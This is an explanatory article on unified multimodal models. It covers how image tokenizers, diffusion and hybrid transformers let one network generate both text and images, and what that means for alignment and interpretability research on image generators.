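# Unified multimodal models and the line between image generators and language models

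## Why image generators were treated as a separate kind of model

An image generator is a program that makes a picture, usually from a written description. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues a piece of text. For years the two fields developed independently and used different designs, according to *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to combine them. A unified multimodal model is a single trained system that both takes in and produces text and images. Developers have published such models since 2023, and the models vary greatly in how much of the network serves both kinds of output.

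The old division between image generators and language models matters to AI alignment, the research on making AI systems do what people intend. Alignment researchers have mostly studied language models, and one common reason for leaving image generators aside is that they seem to be a different kind of model. Whether a particular image generator is different depends on how it works.

### Predicting the next token

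A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word: most common English words are one token each, while Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given the tokens so far, the model returns a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it drew "all", then "the" is now the favourite, at 0.77. This is autoregressive generation, and the probability of a whole text x is the product of the steps:

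p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t. Any probability distribution over sequences can be factored this way, not just one over text. The approach relies on one network being able to learn to estimate all of the factors. In training, the network is given enormous amounts of real text and, at each position, assigns a probability to the token that actually came next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to raise that probability.

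The network is nearly always a transformer. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then passes that list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other tokens (in a language model, only from earlier ones), and a second mechanism reworks each token's list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's hidden state at the top of the stack. A transformer can process any sequence of lists of numbers, whether or not they represent words, and most recent image generators contain one too.

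### Refining a picture from noise

The usual way to generate images is diffusion, which starts from noise and refines the whole picture over several passes. Training begins with a clean image z, which to a computer is just a grid of numbers, and a grid of random noise e of the same size. The two are mixed in some proportion t between 0 and 1:

zₜ = (1 − t)z + te

(Here t is the amount of noise, not the position in a text.) The network receives the mixture and the value of t, and learns to output e − z, the direction from the image to the noise. Its training loss is the squared difference between its output and the true e − z. For example, if a pixel has brightness 0.8 and a noise value of −0.4, then at t = 0.5 the mixture is 0.2 and the correct output is −1.2. Subtracting half of −1.2 from 0.2 gives back the original 0.8.

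To make a new image, the program starts at t = 1 with nothing but noise and goes the other way. At each step, as *SteerFlow* (2026) sets out, it asks the network for the direction v, moves a small distance s against it, and repeats until t reaches 0:

zₜ₋ₛ = zₜ − s · v(zₜ, t)

The program works in small steps instead of one jump because many different images could lie behind the same noisy grid, and a network trained on squared error learns to output their average. *h-Flow* (2026) estimates this average clean image as zₜ − t·v. From pure noise, the average covers the whole training set and is a blur. After a small step, the grid has a little structure, so fewer images fit it and the next average is sharper.

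Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, used this recipe for Stable Diffusion 3. They argued that the network's task is hardest at intermediate noise levels, so they trained it more often there, and one such variant ranked first among the 61 formulations they compared. The straight-line mixture belongs to a method called flow matching, while older diffusion models mixed by a different schedule and learned to predict only the noise. *ConceptAttention* (2025) calls both diffusion for convenience. Both differ far more from next-token prediction than from each other, because a language model fixes each token as it goes, whereas a diffusion model can change every part of the picture until the last pass.

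There were decent reasons to treat image generators as a separate kind of model. Pictures, unlike sentences, have no obvious order. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues objected that autoregressive image models had to impose an arbitrary order on the image and so ignored much of its structure. PixelRNN, an early autoregressive model, generated images pixel by pixel, which took a lot of computation. In a 2025 survey of the field, Zhao and colleagues still judged autoregressive models to be behind diffusion models in image quality.

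### The classic text-to-image pipeline

Diffusion by itself produces an arbitrary image. To produce the image a user asked for, the network needs the request as an extra input, and the classic solution is to attach a second network that processes text.

Rombach and colleagues set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image generator. An autoencoder, trained first, compresses images into a much smaller grid of numbers and can expand that grid back into an image. Denoising happens on the small grid, which takes less computation. A text encoder turns the prompt into hidden states but does not generate text. The denoising network uses those hidden states through a form of attention that lets positions in the image draw information from positions in the text. Stable Diffusion took its text encoder from CLIP, a system OpenAI had trained to match images with captions, and kept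 it frozen, meaning that its weights did not change during training on images.

The program can also strengthen the influence of the prompt. At each step it runs the denoising network twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and amplifies the difference between the two outputs.

This design is still in use, though the text encoders are now full language models. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes one current generator, FLUX.2-klein, as a frozen Qwen3 language model, an autoencoder and an image transformer with 3.9 billion weights. The autoencoder compresses each 8-by-8 block of pixels from 192 numbers to 32. *Lens* (2026) takes its text features from GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion weights. The *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) presents a system with a frozen text encoder of 9 billion weights and an image network of 5 billion. Many image generators therefore contain a large language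 model, but it only supplies hidden states to a separately trained network that outputs only images.

ChatGPT's language model and image generator were once separate programs. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the chatbot used a tool call to reach DALL·E 3, the company's earlier image generator. The language model sent a request and got a picture back, much as it might have used a calculator.

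### What interpretability researchers look for

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal states. Researchers ask what information the hidden states carry, where it is, and whether the network uses it. Probing trains a simple classifier on hidden states to see whether they contain some fact, such as which noun a pronoun refers to. Causal tracing changes a hidden state and checks whether the output changes. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to hidden states during generation to push the output towards a concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite hidden states as combinations of a few features, many of which people can name. It has little in common with the autoencoder that compresses images apart from the name. Alignment researchers hope these tools will reveal things that a model's behaviour may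 hide, especially deception.

The field's categories followed the old division. In *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) classified text-to-image diffusion models separately from language models that can take images as input. They left out unified models because they knew of no studies of those models' internal mechanisms.

### Four claims in one

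The view that image generators are a separate kind of model bundles together four claims:

1. Image generators have their own weights, which no language model uses.
2. They generate by a different process, denoising instead of next-token prediction.
3. They hold different concepts: how things look, as opposed to facts, arguments and intentions.
4. They do not reason or act. A prompt goes in, a picture comes out, and the program stops.

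The claims about weights and process are true of the original Stable Diffusion, apart from its borrowed text encoder. The claim about acting is also true, at least in the sense that the program takes no further action in the world.

The claim that image generators and language models have different concepts always had the weakest support. Esser and colleagues gave text and images separate weights inside their image network because they considered the two representations "conceptually quite different", but they did not measure the difference. Designers have since moved away from separate weights. In FLUX.2-klein, 20 of the 25 transformer blocks process text and image positions with the same weights. There is some evidence that the two kinds of network organise what they know differently. Lin and colleagues report a causal tracing study which found that visual concepts such as an artistic style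 were spread across the layers of the denoising network but could be localised within the text encoder. This finding concerns where the concepts are stored and leaves open whether the concepts themselves differ.

In a short question titled *image generation and alignment* on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, a user asked why the site discussed models like DALL·E and Stable Diffusion so little compared with language models, and offered three guesses. Language models may have caught on early and kept researchers through network effects. They may be more dangerous, for instance if the only alignment risk in an image generator comes from its language embedding. Or they may be no more dangerous and just easier to do research on. Only the second guess depends on the premise that image generators are different in kind. It also assumes the classic pipeline, in which one component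 handles language and another handles pictures.

One explanation for treating image generators separately borrowed a distinction from *Reform AI Alignment*, an essay by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then working at OpenAI. Aaronson divided people who worry about AI into two camps. The "Orthodox" worry almost entirely about an agentic AI, one that pursues goals over many steps, deceiving people and then destroying them. They have little interest in safety research on existing systems, which for Aaronson included DALL·E 2. The "Reform" camp worries at least as much about people misusing AI, and sees existing systems as one of the few places to test safety ideas. In a comment on the essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended the Orthodox side and asked what DALL·E's failures could teach anyone about aligning an agent that might be deceiving them.

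According to the LessWrong answer, Reform-minded people have reason to care about vision systems, which suffer from racial bias and can be fooled by adversarial pictures (images altered for that purpose). The Orthodox have less reason to care, because vision looks much less frightening than language. Many animal species have seen, moved or smelled better than humans for hundreds of millions of years, and none of them gained an advantage to rival the one language gave us.

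This is a reasonable argument about vision alone, and its writer offered it tentatively, asking people in both camps whether it matched their feelings. But it is about seeing, and the question was about making pictures. It also doesn't address systems that have both vision and language. Humans have both, and nobody takes their eyesight as a sign that the rest of the brain is harmless. If one network handles both text and images, the comparison with animals gives no reason to ignore its work with images.

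Any of the four claims can also be false while others are true. LlamaGen, one of the systems in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, uses a language model's architecture to generate images token by token, but it generates only images, so its weights are still separate from those of a language model. Conversely, a single network could use the same weights to write text by next-token prediction and make images by denoising. Some language models now write text by diffusion, which removes the difference in process even though they generate no images. Two networks with no weights in common might learn much the same concepts because they learned from the same world, and a network that handles both text and images might store what it has learned about each in separate places.

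Whether an image generator acts can depend on which parts of the system count as the generator. In MOSS-Image, GPT-6 interprets the user's request, looks up facts and reference pictures, plans the layout box by box and checks that the text will fit. The image network then renders the plan and never receives the reference pictures. The whole system carries out a series of steps towards a goal, but the image network does the same job as earlier image generators.

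These combinations have different consequences for researchers who study image generators to learn about language models. If the weights are shared but the process differs, they are studying part of the same model, though their tools may need to be rebuilt. If only the concepts match, a discovery about one network may well hold for the other, but repairing the first will not change the second.

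## Generating images as tokens in the same sequence as text

A language model can generate images without denoising if a tokenizer first converts images into tokens. An image token stands for a patch or feature of an image. It is usually an entry in a learned list, and it can appear in the same sequence as text tokens. One transformer then predicts both kinds of token with the same weights and by the same process, which removes two of the four supposed differences between image generators and language models.

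### From pixels to tokens and back

An image tokenizer converts pixels into image tokens and back again. An encoder network compresses the image into a coarse grid of vectors (lists of numbers), much as Stable Diffusion's autoencoder does. A quantizer then compares each vector with a codebook, a list of vectors that the tokenizer learned in training, and puts the nearest entry in its place:

token(i, j) = argminₖ ‖v(i, j) − cₖ‖

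Here v(i, j) is the encoder's vector at row i and column j, and cₖ is entry k in the codebook. The language model receives only the number k. A decoder network turns a grid of codebook entries back into pixels.

The rounding loses information, but a language model needs it because the model can only predict items from a finite list. *Argus-Unified* (2026) explains that the codebook's entry numbers can serve as the labels the model learns to predict. According to *VoT* (2026), two early tokenizers, VQ-VAE and VQGAN, established the usual way to train a tokenizer, which is to encode an image, decode it, and adjust the networks to bring the copy closer to the original.

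Adding image tokens to an existing language model takes very few changes. *Liquid* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) added 8,192 image tokens to the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-7B, which already had 256,000 text tokens. The model receives the words "a small dog" as the numbers 235250, 2301 and 5929, and a picture of a dog as a longer sequence of numbers from the new range. The new weights are an input vector and an output row for each image token, and the rest of the architecture is unchanged.

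The model is still trained to predict the next token, whether text or image, and special markers show where an image begins and ends. To make a picture, the program supplies a prompt and the opening marker, and the model produces image tokens from left to right and top to bottom. The product formula for text applies unchanged to a mixed sequence. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, write it with xₜ as either a text token or an image token.

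### How much of a picture survives

Liquid's tokenizer comes from Chameleon, a model that Meta published in 2024. It shrinks each side of the image 16-fold, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32, or 1,024 tokens. With 8,192 (2¹³) entries in the codebook, each token carries at most 13 bits. The original picture uses 24 bits for every pixel, 8 each for red, green and blue:

original: 512 × 512 × 24 = 6,291,456 bits

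tokens: 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits

Each patch of 16 by 16 pixels is reduced from 6,144 bits to 13. This shrinks the whole picture about 470-fold, to 1,664 bytes, the size of about 270 words of plain English.

Much of the detail lost in tokenization is easy to replace. The decoder has learned what grass and skin usually look like, so it can fill in plausible versions. Small letters and particular faces are harder, because a plausible substitute is still wrong. *Emu3.5* (2025), which describes a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, measured this loss for several tokenizers. Each tokenizer converted pictures to tokens and straight back into pixels, with no language model in between, and the test checked how much of the text in them was still legible. After Chameleon's tokenizer, 31.4% of large text was legible but only 0.6% of small text, for an average of 11.6%. Emu3.5's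 tokenizer averaged 41.5%, with 13.0% for small text.

The Emu3.5 codebook has 131,072 entries, which gives each token 17 bits instead of 13. That increase is small, so most of the improvement probably comes from larger networks and from training images rich in text. The score for similarity to the original face rose only from 0.21 to 0.22. A better language model can't repair this kind of loss, because even perfect token predictions won't produce legible small print if no sequence of tokens decodes into it.

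### Why one token at a time is slow

A picture of 1,024 tokens needs at least 1,024 runs of the network, one after another, because each prediction depends on the token drawn just before it. *ScanAR* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for the image version of Emu3.5, which has 34 billion weights. The model took 1,055 runs (1,024 image tokens and 31 markers for the ends of rows) and 64.6 seconds, or about 61 milliseconds a run. Most of that time is spent reading the weights and stored intermediate results from memory, which the hardware has to repeat for every token. A diffusion model usually needs a few dozen runs because it updates the whole picture in each one.

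Generation slows quickly as resolution rises, because doubling a picture's width and height quadruples its tokens. At 1024 by 1024 pixels, Emu3.5 needs 4,096 tokens, and its developers report 512 seconds per picture with plain code and 120 with optimised code.

If reading the weights is the bottleneck, predicting many tokens in one run should take little more time than predicting one. Qu and colleagues trained the model further to predict a whole row at once from the row above. It still generates the first row token by token. A picture now takes 64 runs of about 74 milliseconds each, or 4.69 seconds in total, which is 13.8 times faster than before.

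The drawback of the faster model is that tokens within a row no longer depend on one another. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether pictures match the objects, numbers, colours and positions in their prompts, it scored 82.4%. The ordinary version scored 82.0% after training on the same data, so any loss in quality is negligible by this measure. Qu and colleagues caution that the drawback may matter more for content with fine dependencies along a row. A line of small text seems the most likely example.

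Emu3.5's developers instead adapted the finished model to start with a full grid of noisy image tokens and refine them all in parallel over several passes. The adapted model still writes text one token at a time, but its image generation time fell from 512 seconds to 22. Its GenEval score stayed at 0.86, while its score on DPG-Bench, a benchmark of long and detailed prompts, fell from 88.3 to 87.5.

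This shortcut is diffusion, applied to tokens instead of brightness values. The adaptation used a few billion tokens of training data, compared with about 13 trillion for the original training. So a network that had learned about pictures almost entirely through next-token prediction could switch to denoising with very little further training. This is decent evidence that whether a network uses next-token prediction or denoising reveals little about what it has learned. These scores can't show whether the network represents what it learned in the same way before and after the switch.

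### From Chameleon to Emu3.5

Wu and colleagues name Chameleon and LWM as the pioneers of this design. Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on text and images together, and the model uses its whole transformer for both. It was not a good image generator. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists its GenEval score as 0.39, slightly below Stable Diffusion 1.5's 0.43.

Emu3, the predecessor of Emu3.5, scored 0.54 in the same comparison. It used 8,100 tokens for a 720-by-720-pixel image. Wu and colleagues point out that its developers fine-tuned separate models for generating and understanding images. The two models had the same design and training objective but different weights.

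Wu and colleagues estimate that Liquid cost one-hundredth as much to train as Chameleon because it started from an existing language model. Their main version, with 7 billion weights, scored 0.83 on a test of following simple prompts, the same as SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, while DALL·E 3 scored 0.90. Learning to generate images made small models somewhat worse at language. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, a model with 1 billion weights scored 62.7 after further training on text alone and 55.0 after training on text and images. A model with 32 billion weights showed no such loss, scoring 79.2 after training on text alone and 79.7 after training on both.

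Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses one transformer to understand and generate pictures but deliberately represents them differently for each task. Chen and colleagues argue that the two tasks need different representations, and that using one encoder for both makes understanding worse. Janus-Pro takes in pictures through SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with text, which outputs unrounded vectors. It generates pictures with a codebook of 16,384 entries and a separate output layer. The 7-billion-weight version scored 41.0 on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, compared with 22.4 for the 7-billion-weight Chameleon.

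After Janus-Pro generates a picture, its context contains the picture as codebook entries, but the model was trained to answer questions about images encoded as SigLIP vectors. To answer questions about the new picture, it first has to decode the tokens into pixels and encode those with SigLIP. Its pictures are also small (384 by 384 pixels, or 576 tokens), and it can barely render text in them, scoring 0.001 out of 1 on one benchmark of English text in images.

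Emu3.5 returned to the plain design at a much larger scale. Its training data consisted mostly of frames and transcripts from 63 million internet videos. Of its 34.1 billion weights, 31.2 billion are in transformer layers that process both text and image tokens, and the rest are in the input and output tables. Image tokens make up a little under half of the vocabulary, so about 4% of the weights are specific to images.

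### Tokens for pixels and tokens for meaning

All of these models generate tokens from a tokenizer trained mainly or entirely to reproduce pixels. *VoT* criticises such tokens as "compressed pixel fragments" rather than units of meaning. A word already has a meaning before a language model is trained on it, whereas a codebook entry may represent a texture with an edge running through it. The language model must learn how thousands of these entries combine to depict an object such as a dog.

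The alternative is to derive the tokens from an encoder that is already aligned with language. In *Unified Multimodal Autoregressive Modeling with Shared Context*, Peng, Meng and colleagues (2026) did this for UniAR, an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. They attached the encoder SigLIP 2 to a language model, with a rounding step in between, and trained the system to answer questions about images. This training did not reward copying the image accurately. They then froze the encoder to keep its tokens the same and trained the main model to predict them.

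UniAR's rounding step turns each vector into 64 bits without using a codebook. This allows 2⁶⁴ different codes, far too many to list, so the language model predicts the bits directly. Each patch gets four such codes, from different depths of the encoder, and each generation step covers a block of 2 by 2 patches. One step therefore produces 4 × 4 × 64 = 1,024 bits, compared with 13 for Chameleon. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels takes 256 steps and comes to about 262,000 bits, a 24-fold reduction compared with Chameleon's 470-fold reduction. UniAR gains its speed by producing more bits per step, although its description of the picture is much longer than Chameleon's.

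A decoder that doubles the resolution can turn the same 256 tokens into a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Generating the tokens takes 13 seconds on one A100 processor, compared with 102 seconds for the 4,096 tokens that Janus-Pro would need at that size. Both times leave out the decoder, so the comparison slightly favors UniAR. Because UniAR uses the same tokens for input and output, it does not have to re-encode a picture it has just generated before answering questions about it. Peng and colleagues show this with an example but do not measure how reliably it works.

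The best direct comparison of the two kinds of token comes from Apple. In *MANZANO*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion weights that differed in their tokenizers. The model using tokens from a language-aligned encoder scored 77 on GenEval, while the one using tokens from an autoencoder-style tokenizer scored 65. On WISE, whose prompts require some knowledge of the world, such as what Einstein's favourite instrument was, the scores were 35 and 17. The second model worked with smaller images, so the comparison is not perfectly clean, but Li and colleagues chose that size because it helped the model follow instructions.

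Wu and colleagues got a result in the same direction for understanding. When they replaced Chameleon's tokenizer with a language-aligned one, accuracy on questions about text in images rose from 40.4 to 51.6, even though the images had half the resolution. They had also changed the underlying language model, so the tokenizer may not account for the whole gain. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion, that how faithfully a tokenizer reproduces images does not always match how well a model learns its tokens.

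Tokens for meaning have their own drawback, which is that they lose detail. *Twins* (2026) cites a system that rebuilds images from semantic features alone, which capture what an image shows rather than its exact pixels. Its copies had about 18 times the squared error of those from the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion 3. According to *EvoTok* (2026), training one tokenizer for both meaning and detail makes the two objectives interfere with each other. UniAR's four depths are a compromise. In Peng and colleagues' examples, codes from deep layers preserve what the objects are but lose fine detail, while codes from shallower layers restore much of it.

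Rounding also hurts understanding, whatever the encoder. In the Apple experiment, a model given images as rounded tokens scored 62.3 on documents and charts, while one given unrounded vectors from the same encoder scored 73.3. Apple's model Manzano therefore has one language-aligned encoder that produces unrounded vectors for input images and tokens for images the model generates.

The table compares the models by how much of the network is used for both text and image output. The GenEval scores for Chameleon, Emu3 and Janus-Pro come from Chen and colleagues, and the others from each model's developers.

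| Model | Origin of the image tokens | Weights that serve both text and images | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (2024) | Copying pixels | Whole transformer | 0.39 |
| Emu3 (2024) | Copying pixels | Separate fine-tuned models for generating and understanding images | 0.54 |
| Liquid (2024) | Copying pixels | Whole transformer | – |
| Janus-Pro, 7 billion (2025) | Copying pixels | Transformer, but not the image encoders or output layers | 0.80 |
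| Manzano, 30 billion (2025) | Language-aligned encoder | Whole language model, with a separate diffusion decoder | 0.85 |
| Emu3.5 (2025) | Copying pixels, with some guidance from SigLIP | Whole transformer | 0.86 |
| UniAR (2026) | Language-aligned encoder | Transformer, except four final layers for images only; separate diffusion decoder | 0.85 |

The rise from 0.39 to 0.80 reflects real progress, but the differences among the highest scores mean very little. Li and colleagues observed that GenEval scores level off as models grow and that developers can raise them with targeted training data. UniAR's final training stage used prompts made for GenEval and rewarded the model when an object detector found the right objects in the image.

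Emu3.5 is also evidence that image tokens don't have to carry meaning. Its tokenizer was trained mostly to reproduce pixels, yet it does better than UniAR at writing long English texts in images (0.976 against 0.917). But it has four times as many weights and was trained on roughly ten times as many tokens. Language-aligned tokens may only help a smaller model learn, from less data, what a large enough model can learn without them.

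### Which part determines what the picture contains

Manzano, like UniAR, uses a diffusion model to turn tokens into pixels. The language model receives the prompt and predicts image tokens one at a time. A diffusion decoder with between 0.9 and 3.5 billion weights then renders the picture, guided by those tokens. The system therefore contains a classic image generator, and one could reasonably suspect that this decoder, more than the language model, is responsible for the picture.

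Li and colleagues tested this, in effect, by enlarging one part at a time. They kept the decoder fixed and increased the language model from 300 million to 3 billion weights. The GenEval score rose by 11 points and the WISE score by 12. One prompt described a brick building, a sign with two circles, a leaning rail and a distant church. The smallest model's picture had only the building and the church, the middle sizes added the sign, and a version with 30 billion weights included everything.

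They then kept the language model at 3 billion weights and enlarged the decoder. Human raters found objects much better formed (a gain of 9.9 points), but the pictures followed instructions no better than before. The GenEval score hardly changed, and the WISE score rose by 2. So Manzano's language model largely determines what is in the picture, and its decoder determines how well it is drawn.

The decoders' inputs support the same conclusion. Manzano's decoder takes image tokens where an ordinary text-to-image model takes text, so information in the prompt can reach the picture only through those tokens. UniAR's decoder gets no text either. *ARM* (2026) describes a similar system, built by replacing the text input of a finished diffusion model with image tokens.

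X-Omni, a close relative of UniAR, is a less clear-cut case. *ReasonUni* (2026) describes its tokens as settling layout and content, with the decoder only converting them to pixels. But Peng and colleagues point out that X-Omni's decoder, which has 12 billion weights, also receives the text prompt. If the tokens left out a church that the prompt asked for, the decoder could still add it. A correct picture from X-Omni is therefore weak evidence about what its language model contributed.

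A decoder that isn't given the prompt can still contribute to the image. Emu3.5 has an optional diffusion decoder that works from the same tokens as the standard one but produces images at twice the resolution. It raised the share of legible text in copied images from 41.5% to 51.1%. The diffusion decoder must have either used the tokens better or filled in letters correctly from learned patterns of what letters look like. Making a word on a sign legible arguably changes the image's content.

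For interpretability, this division of labour matters more than whether the system contains a diffusion model. A researcher who wants to know why Manzano put a church in a picture should start with the language model, which predicts image tokens from its hidden states in the same way it predicts words. Studying the decoder alone would mostly explain how it rendered details such as the church's windows.

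Editing is an exception, because tokens do not preserve enough detail to change one object in a photograph and leave the rest as it was. Li and colleagues therefore give the original image to both the language model and the decoder. The language model interprets the instruction, and the decoder copies fine detail directly from the original. Part of the finished picture never passes through the language model's tokens, so explaining such an edit requires examining both networks.

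## Combining a language model with diffusion in one network

Manzano and UniAR leave the denoising to a separate decoder. In a hybrid model, the network that writes text by next-token prediction also makes images by diffusion. A hybrid needs no codebook, because it takes in image patches as lists of ordinary numbers and returns numbers of the same kind, without rounding. Some hybrids use the same weights for text and images. Others contain two full-sized networks, one for text and one for images, which exchange information only through attention.

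### Two losses added together

Zhou, Yu and colleagues at Meta introduced the design in *Transfusion* (2024). They trained a transformer from scratch on equal amounts of text and image data. An autoencoder first turned each 256-by-256-pixel picture into a 32-by-32 grid with 8 numbers at each point. Each 2-by-2 block of the grid became one position in the sequence, so a picture took up 256 positions with 32 numbers at each. Special markers showed where each picture began and ended, as in the models that use image tokens.

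Text and images each have their own training loss, and the hybrid method simply adds them:

L = L_text + λ · L_image

L_text is −log p for the correct next token, averaged over the text. L_image is the mean squared error in the network's estimate of the noise (or, with flow matching, of the direction from image to noise). The number λ sets how much image errors count. Suppose the network gives the correct next word a probability of 0.44, and its noise estimates for a picture have a mean squared error of 0.1. With λ = 5, the value in Transfusion, the total is:

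−ln 0.44 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.82 + 0.5 = 1.32

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this total, so a weight that both tasks use responds to errors of both kinds.

The choice of λ is partly arbitrary because the two losses have no common unit. Zhou and colleagues picked 5 after preliminary experiments and left further tuning to others. *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific reason for weighting the losses in BAGEL, a hybrid from ByteDance. Larger adjustments at each training step made the image loss fall faster, but smaller ones suited the text loss, so the researchers multiplied the text loss by 0.25 as a compromise.

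Zhou and colleagues also trained a series of Chameleon-style models for comparison, using the same data and compute. The autoencoder differed only in its rounding step. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (lower is better). At 7 billion weights, Transfusion scored 16.8 and Chameleon 29.6. Transfusion needed about 1/34 of the compute to match Chameleon's score.

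That is a very large gap, but the comparison is with one early version of image tokens. Emu3.5, which uses tokens from a codebook, later beat the best Transfusion model on GenEval, though it was also much larger. Denoising was the more efficient way to learn in 2024, but this doesn't show that token-based models can't eventually do as well. The hybrid also isn't the only alternative to tokens. *Multimodal Flow* (2026) describes a model that denoises text as well, as continuous vectors, and that did better on images than a hybrid with the same training budget.

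### Attention over a mixed sequence

A language model's rule of looking only backwards is a poor fit for a picture, where the patch in the top left corner would have to do without everything below it and to its right. Hybrid models therefore relax the rule inside images. Position i may attend to (draw information from) position j if:

j ≤ i, or i and j belong to the same image

A sequence might consist of the words "a dog", then the patches of a picture, then the word "barks". "Dog" can attend to "a" and itself. Every patch can attend to both words and all the other patches. "Barks" can attend to everything before it. Text generation works as it does in an ordinary language model, since no word depends on a later one.

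Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of letting image patches attend to one another in a model with 0.76 billion weights. The model's FID was 61.3 with ordinary causal attention and 20.3 when patches could attend to one another. The difference almost vanished (16.8 against 16.7) in a version with extra image layers at the input and output, because those layers already mix information between neighbouring patches. Patches evidently need to exchange information in both directions, but they can do so through either attention or these extra layers.

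Training also has to reconcile two needs: the network learns denoising from noised pictures, but it should learn to describe pictures from clear ones. When a caption follows a noised picture, the network has to predict the caption from that noised version. The picture came first in a fifth of Transfusion's training pairs. When Zhou and colleagues capped the noise in those pairs at half the schedule, the small model's captioning score rose from 25.4 to 29.4. Later developers mostly solved the problem by adding a clean copy of each picture and preventing anything later in the sequence from attending to the noised one.

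### From prompt to finished picture

Suppose a user asks Transfusion for "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". The program runs the transformer over the prompt as it would for any text. The next token it samples is the marker that opens an image, which switches the program from next-token prediction to diffusion. The program then adds 256 positions to the end of the sequence and fills them with random numbers.

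The program then runs the transformer again. At each image position, a small input layer turns the 32 noisy numbers and the current noise level into a hidden state. Each transformer layer updates that hidden state with information from the prompt and the other patches. A small output layer converts the final hidden state into an estimate of the noise in the patch. The program removes part of the estimated noise, replaces the old numbers with the result and starts the next pass. After 250 passes, it adds the closing marker. The autoencoder's decoder expands the grid into pixels, and the program returns to next-token prediction, so the model can continue with text or start another picture.

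The prompt's hidden states stay the same throughout denoising because text positions can't attend to the noise that comes after them, so the program can compute these states once and store them. In Transfusion, the transformer that computes them also does the denoising, whereas the classic pipeline uses a text encoder to supply similar hidden states to a separate denoising network.

This procedure was slow. Each pass takes two runs of the network if the program strengthens the influence of the prompt, so a picture of 256 positions takes 500 runs. Later developers reduced the number by distillation, which trains a copy of the model to reach the original's result in a few runs instead of many. The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) gives 4 to 8 runs for Tencent's hybrid, and *SenseNova-U1* (2026) reports a cut from 100 runs to 8 for a hybrid from the Chinese company SenseTime.

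### One transformer for text and images

Transfusion uses nearly all of its weights for both text and images. In the simplest version, the layers that serve only images hold less than 0.5% of the weights, and in the best version with 7 billion weights they hold about 4%. That version scored 0.63 on GenEval, between SDXL (0.55) and Stable Diffusion 3 (0.68). It averaged 66.1% on a set of language tests, the same as Llama 1, a Meta language model of the same size. One set of weights can therefore both predict the next token and denoise images about as well as separate networks of that period did.

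HunyuanImage 3.0 applies the same design to a much larger model. Tencent started from an already trained language model with 80 billion weights, about 13 billion of which are active for any one token. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 64 sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router that sends each token to 8 of them. One more sub-network processes every token.

HunyuanImage 3.0 takes some steps that Transfusion does not. It can first write out its reasoning and a fuller description of the picture. It then predicts one token for the picture's size and another for its proportions, which range from 1:4 to 4:1. For a 1024 by 1024 pixel picture, the program adds 4,096 positions of noise. The attention rule is the same as Transfusion's, except that when a training sequence contains several noised pictures, later positions cannot attend to the earlier noised ones.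 This exception never applies when the model is in use, because each finished picture goes back into the sequence as a clean input before anything else follows.

Text and image tokens can use the same weights, but the router can send them to different experts. Tencent's researchers generated pictures from 1,000 prompts and counted which experts each type of token activated. The two distributions differed more in deeper layers, and some experts processed mostly image tokens. So the model partly separates text from images by itself, although both still use the same attention weights and common sub-network. The counts don't show whether the specialised experts hold different concepts or just convert the same concepts into different outputs.

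Show-o2 does more of its computation in parts used only for images. Xie, Yang and Shou (2025) built it from the 1.5-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. They added a flow head, which consists of several more transformer layers that turn the language model's hidden states into denoising directions. With the flow head, the smaller version has about 2 billion weights.

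Show-o2 represents a picture the same way whether it is reading or generating it. One set of layers imitates the image encoder SigLIP to extract what the picture shows, another preserves detail, and the model combines their outputs. It also uses Transfusion's attention rule. To teach it to write illustrated stories, Xie and colleagues added noise to every picture in a sequence 30% of the time. The rest of the time, they left some of the earlier pictures clean.

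Show-o2 was trained in two stages. The first froze the language model and trained only the flow head and the layers that prepare the image input. After this stage, the smaller version scored 0.63 on GenEval. The second stage trained the whole model on selected data and raised the score to 0.73. The first score shows that a language model never trained to generate images can supply hidden states good enough for a respectable image generator, which suggests that the flow head does much of the generation. A transformer shared between text and image generation may therefore not be the main contributor to both.

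### Two transformers joined by attention

BAGEL has separate weights for text and for image generation. Deng and colleagues made two copies of a Qwen2.5 language model, each with 7 billion weights. One copy processes text and the features of input images from the encoder SigLIP 2. The other processes patches of the autoencoder's representation, which BAGEL uses to generate images. The two copies run in parallel on the same sequence and exchange information through attention in every layer.

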